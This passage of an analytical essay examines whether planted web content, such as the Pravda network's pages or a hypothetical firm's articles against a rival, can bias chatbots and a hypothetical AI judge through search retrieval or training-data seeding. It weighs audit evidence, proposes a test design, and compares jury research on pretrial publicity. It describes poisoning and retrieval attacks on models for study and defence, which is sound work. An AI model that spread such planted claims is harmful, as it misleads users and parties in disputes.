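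A bigger difficulty is that thin coverage and seeding are compatible explanations, because planted text should have the most influence where there is little other text, in training as well as in search. Alyukov and colleagues reasoned instead that successful grooming would produce Pravda links across all kinds of questions. Their evidence against deliberate targeting is that Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered it. That is a reasonable inference about Pravda's methods, but a roofing contractor could still be vulnerable to a rival that publishes the only articles about it, because the rival needs no skill at finding data voids.

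### Why the audits can't separate training from retrieval

Both audits tested finished products that combine a model with a search engine. Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot decide whether to search, as it would for an ordinary user, though asking for sources with web addresses probably encouraged searching. NewsGuard included two chatbots that don't cite sources but didn't report their results separately. Neither audit repeated its questions on the same model with search turned off.

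Some of NewsGuard's results must come from retrieval. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated February 20, 2025, and NewsGuard published its audit two weeks later, on March 6. No developer could have collected the article, trained a model on it and released the model in that time. For older claims, the answers could have come from retrieval, training data or both.

NewsGuard's later results are also inconclusive. *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reported that the chatbots failed to counter Pravda's claims 24% of the time, counting both false answers and failures to respond, down from 52% on the same measure in March. A drop this large in about three months looks more like the result of a change in search or in the chatbots' instructions than of retraining, but the questions may also have changed.

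Most audits from 2026 measure retrieval, intentionally or not. The largest is *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), from a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga. The team collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election and counted citations of sources that hostile states own or influence. These appeared in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. The rate did not rise before the election, so the team attributes most of the difference between languages to how the assistants choose sources rather than to a coordinated campaign. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of these citations, and most of the rest were to overt Russian state media and institutions.

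That audit also weakens the idea that hostile sources appear because a topic has little coverage, since they appeared most often on well-documented topics. A user who asks in Russian gets Russian pages, many of them from state outlets, even when there is plenty of coverage in other languages. But the answers were generally factual, so citing a state outlet is weak evidence that an answer adopts its view.

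For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI, an organisation that studies disinformation, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large with questions built from claims that pro-Kremlin sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. Each model repeated the claims in about 70% of 128 answers, but Claude presented a claim as true in only roughly 20% of answers and Mistral in roughly 34%. One question was about a Ukrainian village that Russia said it had captured in July 2026, which was almost certainly too recent for either model to have learned about in training.

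Other tests of finished products in 2026 gave mixed results. The British research group Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims spread by a sanctioned Russian organisation. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, and 52% directly refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines, as Abu-Fadel (2026) describes in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, but the AI summaries above search results did worse, Huo (2026) reported in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*. A chatbot that refutes a retrieved claim must be relying on either other pages or what it learned in training, and these tests don't show which.

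Two studies from 2026 come closer to separating the effects of training data and web search. One of them, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested the same models on the same multiple-choice news questions for 14 days, with web search on and off. Without search, error rates rose by 31 to 46 percentage points, but the models still answered 51% to 61% of questions correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. This is the right comparison, but the questions tested knowledge of ordinary news, not planted claims.

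*Friend or Foe?* (2026) tests models themselves instead of search products. The researchers questioned four open models about ten disputed wartime narratives. The models share a base model but were further trained for different language communities. When questioned in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. Training evidently changed how these models respond to propaganda, but the effect was the opposite of what their intended users would suggest. Because the researchers didn't control the training text, the comparison can't show whether planted pages were responsible.

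### A judge that cannot search

There is strong evidence that retrieval is the better attack on systems that search the open web. That evidence doesn't apply to an AI judge that sees only the record. The judge can't search for the building firm's article, and the contractor's lawyer would object if the firm put the article into the record. Restricting a judge to the record therefore blocks the easier attack, but the firm could still try to seed the training data, which is harder.

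A model can bring learned knowledge into a task that is supposed to rely on supplied data. In an example from *Epistemic Blinding* (2026), researchers had a model rank cancer genes using data they gave it. The gene KRAS came fifth when the names were hidden and first when they were shown. With the names shown, the model's explanation also mentioned existing drugs that appeared nowhere in the data. This extra knowledge was true, and nobody had planted it, but the model would have no obvious reason to leave out a false reputation it had learned the same way.

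Blocking a website helps only with retrieval. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight sites that carry user-written pages, an altered page on those sites could no longer reach the agent, and report quality fell by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale. But other sites can repeat the claim, so a block may not keep it out of the search results. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 to 1 out of 34. The number of answers that agreed with the claims did not clearly change, though the sample was too small to show much.

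Retraining would remove the influence if the developer first removed the text from the training data. A developer that doesn't know about the article will probably collect it again, along with any new copies. An institution that has tested one version of a model may also keep using it long after a cleaner one exists.

The building firm can also pursue both routes at once, because crawlers can collect an article written for search engines, and any effect on later models takes no extra work. Stoner's false championship stayed on Wikipedia from early 2025 until editors removed it, within minutes of the blog post about it. A developer that used a copy of Wikipedia from that period may have trained a model on the false claim. Even if seeding isn't worth doing by itself, it may happen as a side effect of retrieval attacks that are worthwhile.

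### Evidence that would settle it

A full test would give the same cases to a neutral judge and a seeded one, with and without a planted article in the input.

| | No article in the input | Article in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without planted text | A | B |
| Trained with planted text | C | D |

Here each letter stands for the share of cases that the party loses. C − A is the effect of training alone, the one that matters for a judge confined to the record. If the contractor loses 40% of cases in A and 46% in C, seeding has made it lose six more cases in every hundred. B − A is the effect of retrieval alone. The routes may also reinforce each other, because a model already biased against the contractor may give more weight to a hostile article. In that case D − C would be larger than B − A.

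The studies so far cover parts of this table. The Cornell experiment compared A with B, but used recommendations instead of verdicts. The experiments with planted comments compared A with C, but measured which of two names the model preferred, without giving it a case to decide. Audits of commercial chatbots can't fill in C, because outsiders don't know what text the models were trained on.

Auditors of commercial models can still narrow down the source of a false claim by switching search off. If the claim disappears, it probably came from retrieval. If it persists, the model either learned it or is agreeing with a suggestive question. To tell these apart, an auditor could also ask about equally plausible false claims that nobody has published. If the model accepts the published claims more often than these, it probably learned something from the web, though not necessarily from text the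 suspected party planted.

Dates also help, because a claim first published after a model's training data ends can only have come through retrieval. When search is on, auditors also need a log of every page the system read, because citations are incomplete. GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without citing anything, so an answer with no links is not evidence that the model relied on its training.

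## The case from the courtroom: publicity prejudices jurors and the effect lasts

Psychologists have been testing since the 1960s whether reading about a case beforehand changes how people judge it. In a typical experiment, some volunteers read damaging news stories about a defendant while others read unrelated news. Everyone then watches or reads the same trial and gives a verdict as a mock juror. Because the researchers assign the stories at random, a difference in verdicts must come from the stories or from chance.

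These experiments also avoid a problem with most chatbot audits, where the effects of training and retrieval are mixed together. The mock jurors have no newspaper in front of them when they decide, so the coverage can affect the verdict only through what they took from it earlier. If an AI judge sees only the record, web content can likewise affect its decision only through training.

### The size of the effect

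A 1999 meta-analysis by Steblay, Besirevic and colleagues statistically combined the results of all 44 studies of negative publicity completed by then and found that such publicity hurts defendants, according to The Jury Expert's *Pretrial Publicity, Voir Dire, and Challenges for Cause* (2013). *The Effects of Pre- and Post-Venire Publicity on Juror Decision-Making* (Daftary-Kapur, 2009) gives the average effect as a correlation of *r* = 0.16, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If half of all jurors saw the publicity and half of all jurors convict, this means that 58% of those who saw it convict, compared with 42% of those who didn't.

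That average includes studies that asked for an opinion before any trial. Among jurors who had seen the trial but not yet discussed it, the correlation was 0.10, or about 55% against 45%. After jurors deliberated, it was 0.15.

A later meta-analysis by Locatelli, Fulero and Kluwe (2011) drew on 99 studies and found an average correlation of 0.32 before the trial and 0.16 after it. The two averages come from partly different studies, but they suggest that the evidence removes about half of the prejudice. The team also estimated that 95% of individual studies should find a correlation between −0.22 and 0.55, so it is not very surprising when a single study finds no effect, or even a reversed one.

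The effect was largest when the evidence was moderately strong. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a prejudiced judge and a neutral one disagree only about close cases. Studies with more realistic trials found smaller effects, which is a reason for caution about the averages. But Steblay and colleagues found larger effects among community members than among the students used in many experiments.

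*The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, a master's thesis from Purdue University, analysed 98 effects of publicity, both hostile and favourable to the defendant. Hostile coverage was associated with stronger beliefs in guilt, and favourable coverage with weaker ones. The size of the effect depended on factors including the crime, the medium, the delay before the verdict, whether the researchers measured individual jurors or whole juries, and whether the study had been published. A difference between published and unpublished studies can be a sign that journals prefer certain results.

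Most of this research concerns criminal guilt, but the building firm and its roofing contractor would be in a civil dispute. A review chapter, *Pretrial Publicity's Effects on Jurors' and Judges' Decisions* (2024), concludes that publicity can influence civil trials too.

### A shadow jury for the Sean Bell case

Judges have often dismissed these experiments as artificial. The judge who considered whether to move Timothy McVeigh's trial for the Oklahoma City bombing trusted personal courtroom experience more than research "consisting of largely simulated trials". The complaint has some basis, since many experiments have students read one article and then, within a week, a short summary of a trial. *Are Lab Studies on PTP Generalizable?* (Daftary-Kapur and Penrod, 2014) describes an experiment on pretrial publicity (PTP) designed to answer this complaint. The experiment used a shadow jury,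 a group of people who follow a real trial and reach their own verdicts.

In November 2006, New York police officers fired 50 shots at a car outside a nightclub in Queens. They killed Sean Bell, who was due to marry later that day, and wounded two of his friends. The officers' lawyers said an officer had believed one of the men was reaching for a gun, but nobody found one. About a thousand articles on the case appeared, some condemning the officers and others defending them. The defence asked to move the trial because of hostile coverage, and the prosecution replied with examples of favourable coverage. The judge refused the request, and the officers chose to be tried by a judge instead of a jury.

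The researchers recruited two groups of eligible jurors through Craigslist. Of the 115 people in New York, where the case had been in the news, 85% knew of it. Most of the 156 people in Boston knew nothing about it. Two weeks before the trial, the researchers gave the Bostonians five or ten articles that favored one side, chosen from those the lawyers had submitted when arguing over whether to move the trial. The New Yorkers read unrelated articles, so their only exposure to the case was the coverage they had come across themselves.

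Researchers attended every day of the trial and condensed the testimony into half-hour summaries. In six online sessions over ten weeks, participants went through the articles, the opening statements, the witnesses for each side, the closing arguments and the law, then voted on four counts of manslaughter. Each session ended with standard court instructions about publicity.

| | Guilty on at least one count: coverage favoured prosecution | Guilty on at least one count: coverage favoured defence | Gap |
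|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 72.4% | 40.6% | 31.8 points |
| Boston | 62.8% | 40.0% | 22.8 points |

Both gaps are larger than the average from the meta-analyses, probably in part because they come from comparing two opposite slants, while most experiments compare hostile coverage with none. The difference in how guilty the officers seemed was already present after the opening statements and lasted through the evidence, closing arguments and instructions. In the published paper, *Examining pretrial publicity in a shadow jury paradigm* (2014), participants who had seen more coverage were more biased.

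The Boston result is stronger than the New York one because the researchers assigned the Bostonians their articles at random, whereas they had to estimate what each New Yorker had read. Daftary-Kapur explains that coders rated local newspapers' articles on the case and found that 56.5% of those in the *New York Times* favoured the prosecution, compared with 29.8% of those in *Newsday*. Each New Yorker got a score based on which papers they read and how much they said they had read about the case. But people choose their newspapers, and those who already distrusted the police may have chosen different ones from those who admired them. Ken Broda-Bahm, a trial consultant who responded to the study, warned that a sceptic could take the New York result to mean only that people who started out biased stayed biased.

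The claim about delay has the same weakness. Daftary-Kapur and Penrod point out that the New Yorkers first met the coverage about 14 months before the trial and were still biased at the end. But articles kept appearing in those months, and 46.5% of the New Yorkers admitted coming across some coverage during the trial. The Bostonians provide better evidence that the effect lasts, because about ten weeks and a trial separated their reading from their verdicts. That delay is much longer than in most experiments, but well short of 14 months.

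Daftary-Kapur also reports a complicating result from a larger Boston sample of 217 people in 11 groups. Two groups read nothing about the case before the trial, and they averaged 0.91 and 1.10 on a verdict scale from 0 to 2, where higher means guiltier. The six groups that read coverage favouring the prosecution averaged between 0.81 and 1.09, and the three that read coverage favouring the defence averaged between 0.73 and 0.91. The groups were small, so these averages are rough, but the pro-prosecution articles don't seem to have made people much readier to convict than they would have been anyway. More of the gap between the pro-prosecution and pro-defence groups may have come from the pro-defence articles making people readier to acquit.

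The participants also voted alone, without deliberating, and nobody's freedom depended on their answers.

### Publicity that helps a party

Other experiments have found that favourable coverage can influence jurors at least as much as hostile coverage. In *Your Bias is Rubbing Off on Me*, Ruva and Coy ran 96 mock juries with 495 jurors. According to the University of South Florida, the jurors watched recordings of the trial of a babysitter accused over a baby's injuries. A third had read nothing about the case. The rest had read six articles that either mentioned that another child had died in the babysitter's care or described the parents' criminal past and lack of concern for the baby.

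Before deliberation, the jurors who had read about the earlier death were the most likely to vote guilty, and those who had read about the parents were the least likely. According to Palo Alto University's *Bias in the eye of the beholder*, jurors who had read hostile coverage and jurors who had read none both became more lenient during deliberation, and their final verdicts no longer differed significantly. The favourable coverage kept its effect and also influenced jurors who had read nothing, who moved towards acquittal after deliberating with jurors who had read about the parents.

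Even the leading sceptic of publicity effects, Jon Bruschke, a communication scholar at California State University, Fullerton, has found an effect. In a 2016 experiment using trial materials supplied by Ruva, he and several colleagues found that positive publicity affected conviction rates but negative publicity did not.

Criminal juries may be a special case, since they are supposed to acquit if they have a reasonable doubt, and favourable coverage can create one. A civil judge is not required to favour one side in this way. But these results suggest that research on seeding should study favourable content as well as smears. The building firm could publish articles about its own honesty and punctuality instead of attacking the contractor. Those articles would be legally safer and less likely to provoke a reply.

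### How the bias works

In *Effects of Pretrial Publicity on Jurors*, Kerr (1994) reviewed the research and found good evidence that publicity biases verdicts but much less direct evidence about why. Psychologists have since tested several explanations that have different implications for an AI judge.

Anchoring is the tendency to judge later information against the first information one receives, and to adjust too little. A juror who arrives thinking that the officers are probably guilty moves towards acquittal as the defence presents its case, but not as far as the evidence warrants. Daftary-Kapur suggests that this happened in the Bell study, because participants tended to rate the witnesses and the strength of each side's case in line with the articles they had read. These ratings don't prove anchoring, since jurors who misinterpreted the testimony would have given similar ones.

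Hope, Memon and McGeorge (2004) used the term "predecisional distortion" for a juror's tendency to interpret new evidence as more favourable to the side they already lean towards than it really is. In *Positive and Negative Pretrial Publicity*, by Ruva, Guenther and Yarbrough, mock jurors read hostile, favourable or unrelated articles and watched a videotaped murder trial a week later. Hostile and favourable coverage both changed the verdicts, how credible the defendant seemed and the amount of distortion. A later experiment with 648 mock jurors, summarised by Palo Alto University, also found that publicity changed how jurors interpreted the evidence.

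Distortion would be worse for the contractor than a low starting opinion alone, because strong evidence offers less protection when the judge misreads the record.

Jurors can also forget where they learned something, so a juror who honestly promises to decide on the evidence alone can still rely on a newspaper. Ruva, McEvoy and Bryant (2007) had some mock jurors deliberate while others worked alone, listing the trial facts they remembered. After deliberating, those who had read the publicity were more likely to mistake it for trial evidence. Jurors who worked alone did not make this mistake, so discussion seems to have caused it, perhaps because hearing another juror mention a fact makes it seem like part of the trial. In Ruva and Guenther's *From the Shadows into the Light* (2015), 320 students read either hostile coverage or unrelated crime stories a week before the trial. The hostile coverage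 affected their memory as well as their verdicts.

The effect of publicity seems to last longer when the publicity is emotional. Ruva and colleagues found that both kinds of coverage affected how angry jurors were. Kramer, Kerr and Carroll (1990) compared emotional publicity with factual publicity, such as a criminal record, and found that only the effect of the factual kind faded over 12 days. Honess, Charman and Levi (2003) showed people a six-hour re-enactment of a real English fraud case over several days. Those who remembered emotional details from the news, such as the harm to victims, were more likely to convict, but those who remembered only facts, such as the sums involved, were not.

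### The argument that the effect is overstated

In Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury’s Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity*, Bruschke accepts that publicity sometimes matters but argues that psychologists have greatly exaggerated its effect. One reason is that people forget the news quickly. In a 2002 study, people read three front-page stories that named a notorious drug dealer 17 times, and two weeks later only one person could recall the name. Trials also demand close attention, which should give the evidence more influence than a half-remembered article. Real defendants often wait six months to two years for a trial, while most experiments give people at most a few weeks to forget what they read. Bruschke says that none of the experiments' methodological problems is serious by itself, but that they "all put upward pressure on the size of the effect".

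Bruschke's best-known evidence comes from real verdicts. Bruschke and Loges (1999), in *Relationship between pretrial publicity and trial outcomes*, compared federal murder trials with different amounts of coverage. Loges gave the figures for 300 trials from 1993 to 1995 in an interview with WNYC Studios.

| News stories about the case | Convicted at trial |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| 1 to 5 | 92% |
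| 6 to 10 | 68% |
| 11 or more | 81% |

The heavily covered defendants were convicted about as often as those with no coverage. If publicity made juries much more likely to convict, we would expect the conviction rate to rise with the number of stories. According to Cal State Fullerton, a second study of murder and bank robbery cases in Atlanta, Detroit and Los Angeles had similar results. In the murder study, however, defendants with more coverage tended to get longer sentences.

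But the study could easily have missed an effect as large as the one found in experiments. According to Daftary-Kapur, about 46% of the cases had no coverage and 16% had 11 or more stories, which would be about 138 and 48 of the 300 trials. With so few trials, the two-point difference between those groups has a margin of error of about 13 points in either direction. An effect of the average size found by Steblay and colleagues would raise a 79% conviction rate to about 88%, which is well within that margin. (Loges put the share of trials without coverage at 70%, which would leave even fewer in the other groups.)

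Heavily covered cases also differ from other cases in ways that could hide a bias. For example, Bruschke himself suggests that publicity may bring a defendant more resources. The study counted stories without measuring whether they were hostile, and the researchers did not know what the jurors had read. Oregon State University quotes Loges as saying that courts have developed ways of dealing with publicity. If those methods work, a lack of difference in the final verdicts would show that the courts had succeeded, not that jurors are immune, and it would be no reason to think that an AI judge without such safeguards would be unaffected.

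Another study of real trials did find an effect. Devine, Buddenbaum and colleagues (2009) surveyed judges, lawyers and jurors about cases in Indiana courts. Publicity was related to verdicts even after the researchers allowed for the strength of the evidence. When they divided the cases by strength, the relationship was statistically significant only in those with moderately strong evidence. An average over all trials, many of them one-sided, could hide such an effect. However, the study relied on the judge to say whether there had been significant publicity, so its measure of publicity was also imperfect.

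In Cal State Fullerton's *Radio microphone and crime headlines*, Bruschke also notes that 80% to 90% of criminal cases end in conviction, but some famous ones did not. O.J. Simpson and the police officers who beat Rodney King were acquitted, and the Menendez brothers' first trial ended in a hung jury. This is weak evidence, because surprising acquittals are the ones people remember, and wealthy defendants can afford excellent lawyers.

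The argument about forgetting is stronger, but a person who can't recall a drug dealer's name may still have the impression the stories made. A juror who saw the defendant in court might recognise the name or remember the crime. The Bostonians in the Bell study were still biased after ten weeks, though nobody knows whether the bias would have lasted a year.

Some shortcuts in experiments may understate the effect rather than exaggerate it. Mock jurors usually read one article, while a notorious defendant may be in the news for months. Palo Alto University's *Extra! Extra! Read all about it* summarises a study of 1,831 articles about 20 death penalty cases, an average of about 92 per case, most of them negative. If ten articles bias people more than five do, as in the Bell study, experiments with a single article may underestimate the bias in heavily publicised cases.

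Bruschke calls the evidence "still a little equivocal", which seems fair for real trials. The experiments are good evidence that reading about a case beforehand can change the verdict of someone who later hears the evidence, but much weaker evidence of how many real defendants have gone to prison because of publicity. The experimental result may matter more for AI judges, because the main question there is whether an earlier opinion can persist after the judge sees a record that ought to replace it.

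### How a model differs from a juror

The most important difference is exposure. The Bostonians read five or ten articles of about 500 words each, all about one case, and knew they were taking part in a study. A web article about the contractor would be a tiny part of a model's training text. We therefore can't use the correlation of 0.16 among jurors to estimate how likely a planted article is to create an opinion in a model. The experiment with 6,400 scripted Chinese news articles, added near the end of a model's pretraining, is closer to what jurors experience, but few firms could arrange that for a future model. The juror research is useful only for suggesting how a model's opinion, once formed, might affect a verdict.

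Models retain information differently from jurors, mostly in ways that make the problem worse. A juror's memory of the news fades during a long wait for trial, but a model's weights do not change after training ends, however long the contractor waits for a hearing. Further training can weaken an association. Jurors also sometimes forget where they heard a claim, while a model may never have linked it to a source.

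Jurors hear evidence over days or weeks and form a leaning that affects how they interpret what they hear next. An AI judge usually receives the whole record at once and can reread it before answering. This could reduce distortion, or it could just let the model find more reasons for the opinion it began with, and experiments on jurors can't show which.

It is even harder to say what would take the place of a juror's motives in a language model. Jurors may feel angry on a victim's behalf, worry about releasing a dangerous person, or want to look fair to the other jurors. A language model has learned from text written by people with such motives, and its verdicts might show the same influence whether or not it feels anything. If so, an emotional story about a family left without a roof would bias it more than a list of missed deadlines. Post-training also rewards models for following instructions,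 so they may be better than jurors at setting an opinion aside when told to, or they may only be better at sounding as if they have.

Finally, an institution can test a model for bias by giving copies of it the same trial record with and without the parties' names swapped. A court can't do this with a juror, who would remember the first trial, so psychologists have to compare groups of people and can't tell which individual jurors were swayed by the news. Testing a model takes minutes, and an institution can repeat the test across hundreds of records to find a bias too small to show in any one verdict. But a panel of copies lacks a protection that juries have. Jurors have usually read different things, so one of them may challenge a prejudiced colleague. Copies of one model all learned from the same text and could reach a unanimous verdict because of a bias they share.

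## What courts do about publicity, and how well it works

American courts deal with publicity mainly by trusting jurors. According to the encyclopedia article *Publicity in Criminal Cases*, courts assume that voir dire can identify biased jurors and that the others can ignore the publicity when a judge tells them to. Loges's suggestion that courts have learned to deal with publicity depends on whether such remedies work. Kerr reviewed the research on continuance, voir dire, instructions and deliberation in 1994 and found that, with few exceptions, it cast doubt on all four.

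### What the law expects of jurors

The modern standard comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Irvin v. Dowd* (1961). Jurors may know about a case and even have an opinion on it, as long as they can set that opinion aside and decide on the evidence presented in court.

Irvin stood trial for one of six murders around Evansville, Indiana. Newspapers that reached about 95% of the homes in the county had reported his confession and his earlier convictions. The trial court excused 268 of 430 potential jurors because they had fixed opinions about his guilt. Of the 12 who served, eight thought he was guilty, though each promised to be impartial. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It set a standard that relies on jurors to put their opinions aside, but it doubted that these jurors could. Although it accepted that their promises were sincere, it gave them little weight because an opinion "unconsciously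 fights detachment" once a person has formed it.

Five years later, in *Sheppard v. Maxwell* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court put more emphasis on limiting what jurors see. The case involved a man tried for killing his pregnant wife. The Court said that a judge who thinks news coverage is reasonably likely to prevent a fair trial should postpone the trial until the threat fades or move it to a county with less publicity. It added that the trial judge should have controlled what police, witnesses and lawyers told the press.

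In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Court was more confident in jurors. Jeffrey Skilling, former chief executive of the energy company Enron, asked to move his fraud trial out of Houston. The trial judge refused, and the jury convicted him on 19 counts and acquitted him on nine, according to the U.S. Supreme Court (2010). The justices found no reason to presume the jury was prejudiced. Their reasons included Houston's size, the time since Enron's collapse, the nature of the news stories and the acquittals, according to the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*. The stories did not contain "vivid, unforgettable information" such as a confession, according to the opinion, quoted in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *High court rules former Enron executive got fair trial*. Justice Alito wrote separately that careful voir dire can often produce an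 impartial jury even in a hostile community, The Jury Expert reports.

The acquittals are weaker evidence of fairness than they may seem, because even a prejudiced jury can acquit on a poorly supported count.

### Telling jurors to disregard what they know

Kramer, Kerr and Carroll (1990), in *Pretrial publicity, judicial remedies, and jury bias*, tested three remedies on 617 adults from jury rolls and 14 students. They used two kinds of publicity, one factual and one that was emotional but contained nothing directly incriminating. After the trial and before deliberating, the mock jurors gave a verdict, rated their confidence in it, estimated the likelihood of guilt and recommended a sentence. Instructions to ignore the publicity did not reduce the effect of either kind.

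Psychologists have done much more research on inadmissible evidence, which jurors hear in court before the judge tells them to ignore it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (2006), a meta-analysis by Steblay and colleagues, combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. The evidence still influenced verdicts after the instruction, whichever side it favoured. The team described the remaining effect as small but "quite robust" (quoted in Stetson University, 2025).

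Telling jurors to disregard information sometimes increases its effect. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) describes an early experiment in which 30 mock juries heard a recording of a car accident case. Juries awarded an average of $33,000 when they learned that the defendant had no insurance, $37,000 when they learned that he had some, and $46,000 when they learned that he had some but the judge told them to disregard it. These averages are rough because few juries heard each version, and later studies have found this effect only some of the time.

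Jurors may fail to follow an instruction because they don't want to. Someone who has heard strong evidence of guilt may think it wrong to ignore that evidence, and people sometimes resist an order simply because it limits their freedom, which psychologists call reactance. According to Stetson University, jurors also often find the wording of instructions hard to understand.

Jurors who do want to obey may find it hard. In one experiment, researchers told students not to think of a white bear, and the students reported thinking of one more than once a minute. One explanation is that people have to keep a thought in mind to check that they are not thinking it.

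More seriously, the information may already have changed what a person believes about other things. Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to distinguish real suicide notes from fake ones, then told some that they had done well and others that they had done badly. The researchers later revealed that all the notes were fake and the scores meant nothing. Students who had received good scores still expected to do well on a real version of the task. One had decided that she was good at it because she enjoyed Sylvia Plath's poetry, and she still had that explanation after learning that her score was meaningless.

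### When an instruction works

Steblay and colleagues found that jurors may comply better when the judge explains why they should ignore the evidence. Kassin and Sommers (1997) showed in an experiment that the kind of explanation matters. They gave students a summary of a weak murder case. Some versions included a secretly recorded phone call in which the defendant incriminated himself.

| What the mock jurors learned | Voted guilty |
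|---|---|
| No recording | 24% |
| Recording, which the judge allowed | 79% |
| Recording, which the judge excluded because police had no warrant | 55% |
| Recording, which the judge excluded because it was inaudible | 24% |

The students ignored the recording when they had reason to think it was unreliable, but many used it when the only objection was that police had obtained it illegally. The meta-analysis also found that instructions to ignore evidence were weak when they gave illegality as the reason. In Pickel (1995), a legal explanation worked worse than no explanation.

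A judge trying to counter publicity can tell jurors that a newspaper article is not evidence, but often can't tell them that it is false, because its truth may be what the trial has to decide.

Even a retraction may not remove the whole effect. In an experiment by Golding and Hauselt (1994), participants rated how nice a teaching assistant was on a scale from one to ten. The average was 9.33 among those who had heard nothing bad about her and 6.58 among those who had heard an unflattering story. When the storyteller added "I probably shouldn't have told you those things", the average was 6.71. When the storyteller instead said the story was about somebody else, the average was 8.09. The retraction removed just over half of the damage, while the request to ignore a story that might be true removed almost none.

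Jurors may discount a story if they have reason to distrust whoever spread it, even if they don't know the story is false. In *Hype and Suspicion* (1997), Fein and colleagues had mock jurors read hostile coverage a few days before a trial transcript. The coverage made them more likely to vote guilty unless it also contained information that prompted suspicion. Wistrich and colleagues describe a second study, by Fein, McCloskey and Tomlinson (1997), which used both publicity and inadmissible testimony. Instructions to disregard the information did not help, but suspicion about the motives for releasing it reduced or eliminated its effect.

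This remedy could help a roofing contractor if jurors knew that a rival in the dispute had published the hostile articles, but it is useless if nobody knows where the accusation came from.

*Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (2025) tested suspicion together with three other ideas: giving jurors a substantive reason to ignore the evidence, having them commit to ignoring it, and asking them to advise future jurors. In the first experiment, the researchers tried every combination of the four and found that they worked best together. In the second, mock jurors who received all four along with the usual instructions convicted significantly less often than those who received only the instructions. This is encouraging, but fewer convictions are not always an improvement, because the goal is the verdict jurors would have reached without the evidence. Some earlier studies found that jurors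 overcorrected, treating a defendant more favourably than if they had never heard the evidence.

Wistrich and colleagues conclude from the whole literature that people are more likely to succeed in ignoring information if they don't need it to reach a sound decision, it isn't vivid or emotional, and they aren't under heavy mental strain. The most important condition is that they have some reason to doubt that the information is true. Damaging coverage of a close case often doesn't meet several of these conditions.

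### Waiting for the publicity to fade

When Kramer and colleagues tested a continuance, they found that only the effect of factual publicity faded over 12 days. This fits the Supreme Court's point in *Skilling* about vivid, unforgettable information, since a long delay should help more with a story about accounting than with one about a murdered child.

But twelve days is a very short continuance, and the evidence on delay is thin. According to The Jury Expert (2014), Davis (1986) found that publicity had the same effect whether people saw it immediately before the trial materials or a week earlier. In the shadow-jury study of the Sean Bell case, the bias lasted about ten weeks. None of these experiments shows the effect of a year's delay, which is closer to what a defendant might request.

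### Questioning and educating jurors

Voir dire works only if somebody can recognise a biased juror. Jurors may not know they are biased, because information can affect a person's judgement without their noticing. They may also want to appear fair. In *Irvin*, the Supreme Court suspected that jurors often say they are impartial because they have to answer in front of other people.

In *On the Effectiveness of Voir Dire in Criminal Cases* (1991), Kerr, Kramer and colleagues tested whether questioning prospective jurors could work when nearly everyone in a community had seen the publicity. They asked experienced trial judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers to make the decisions they would make in voir dire, but those decisions did not eliminate the effects of the publicity.

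Dexter, Cutler and Moran (1992) tested a longer and more searching voir dire. It made mock jurors more lenient in general, but it did not close the gap between those who had read hostile publicity and those who hadn't.

The University of South Florida's *Pretrial Publicity Hinders Prosecutors’ Ability to Prove Guilt* points out that the Constitution does not require courts to ask potential jurors what they know about a case. A court can therefore accept a juror's promise to be fair without learning which articles the juror has read.

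Some courts now try to teach jurors about bias. The federal court for the Western District of Washington made a video about implicit bias, meaning prejudice that people don't realise they have. *Trial by Tabloid* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2022) tested the video on 330 undergraduates, who first read either publicity or unrelated articles. About nine days later they viewed a murder trial, some of them after watching the video. Those who had read the publicity were more likely to convict, and the video did not reduce that difference. The court did not design the video specifically for publicity, and the researchers think a more tailored approach might work better.

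### Deliberation

Courts also expect jurors to correct one another, but in the experiment by Kramer and colleagues, deliberation strengthened the bias. If most jurors start with the same prejudice, discussion may give each of them more reasons to keep it.

Real juries often include people who have seen different coverage or none. Ruva and Guenther (2017), in *Keep Your Bias to Yourself*, studied this with 648 mock jurors on 126 juries of four to six people. A week before watching the trial of a woman accused of murdering her husband, each juror read stories that were hostile to her, hostile to him or unrelated to the case. On some juries everyone had read the same kind of story, and on others about half had read one kind and half another.

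Jurors who had read nothing about the case became more inclined to convict when they deliberated with people who had read hostile stories about the defendant. These mixed juries ended up about as biased as juries on which everyone had read the stories.

Mixing did help with jurors who had read stories against the husband, which favoured the defendant. Before deliberation, 74% of them voted not guilty. Afterwards, the figure was 84% among those who deliberated with people who had read the same stories, and 64% among those on mixed juries. Ruva and Guenther conclude that juries whose members have read opposite slants can reach less biased decisions. But opposing biases can offset each other in a vote even if jurors still misread the evidence. Deliberation did not change how jurors interpreted the evidence, probably because they had already interpreted it while listening to the trial.

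In the babysitter experiment by Ruva and Coy, the influence of the favourable coverage, but not the hostile coverage, spread to unexposed jurors. Juries acquitted the babysitter every time when all their members had read the favourable coverage, and 81% of the time when about half had, according to the University of South Florida. Juries that had read only hostile coverage convicted her 38% of the time.

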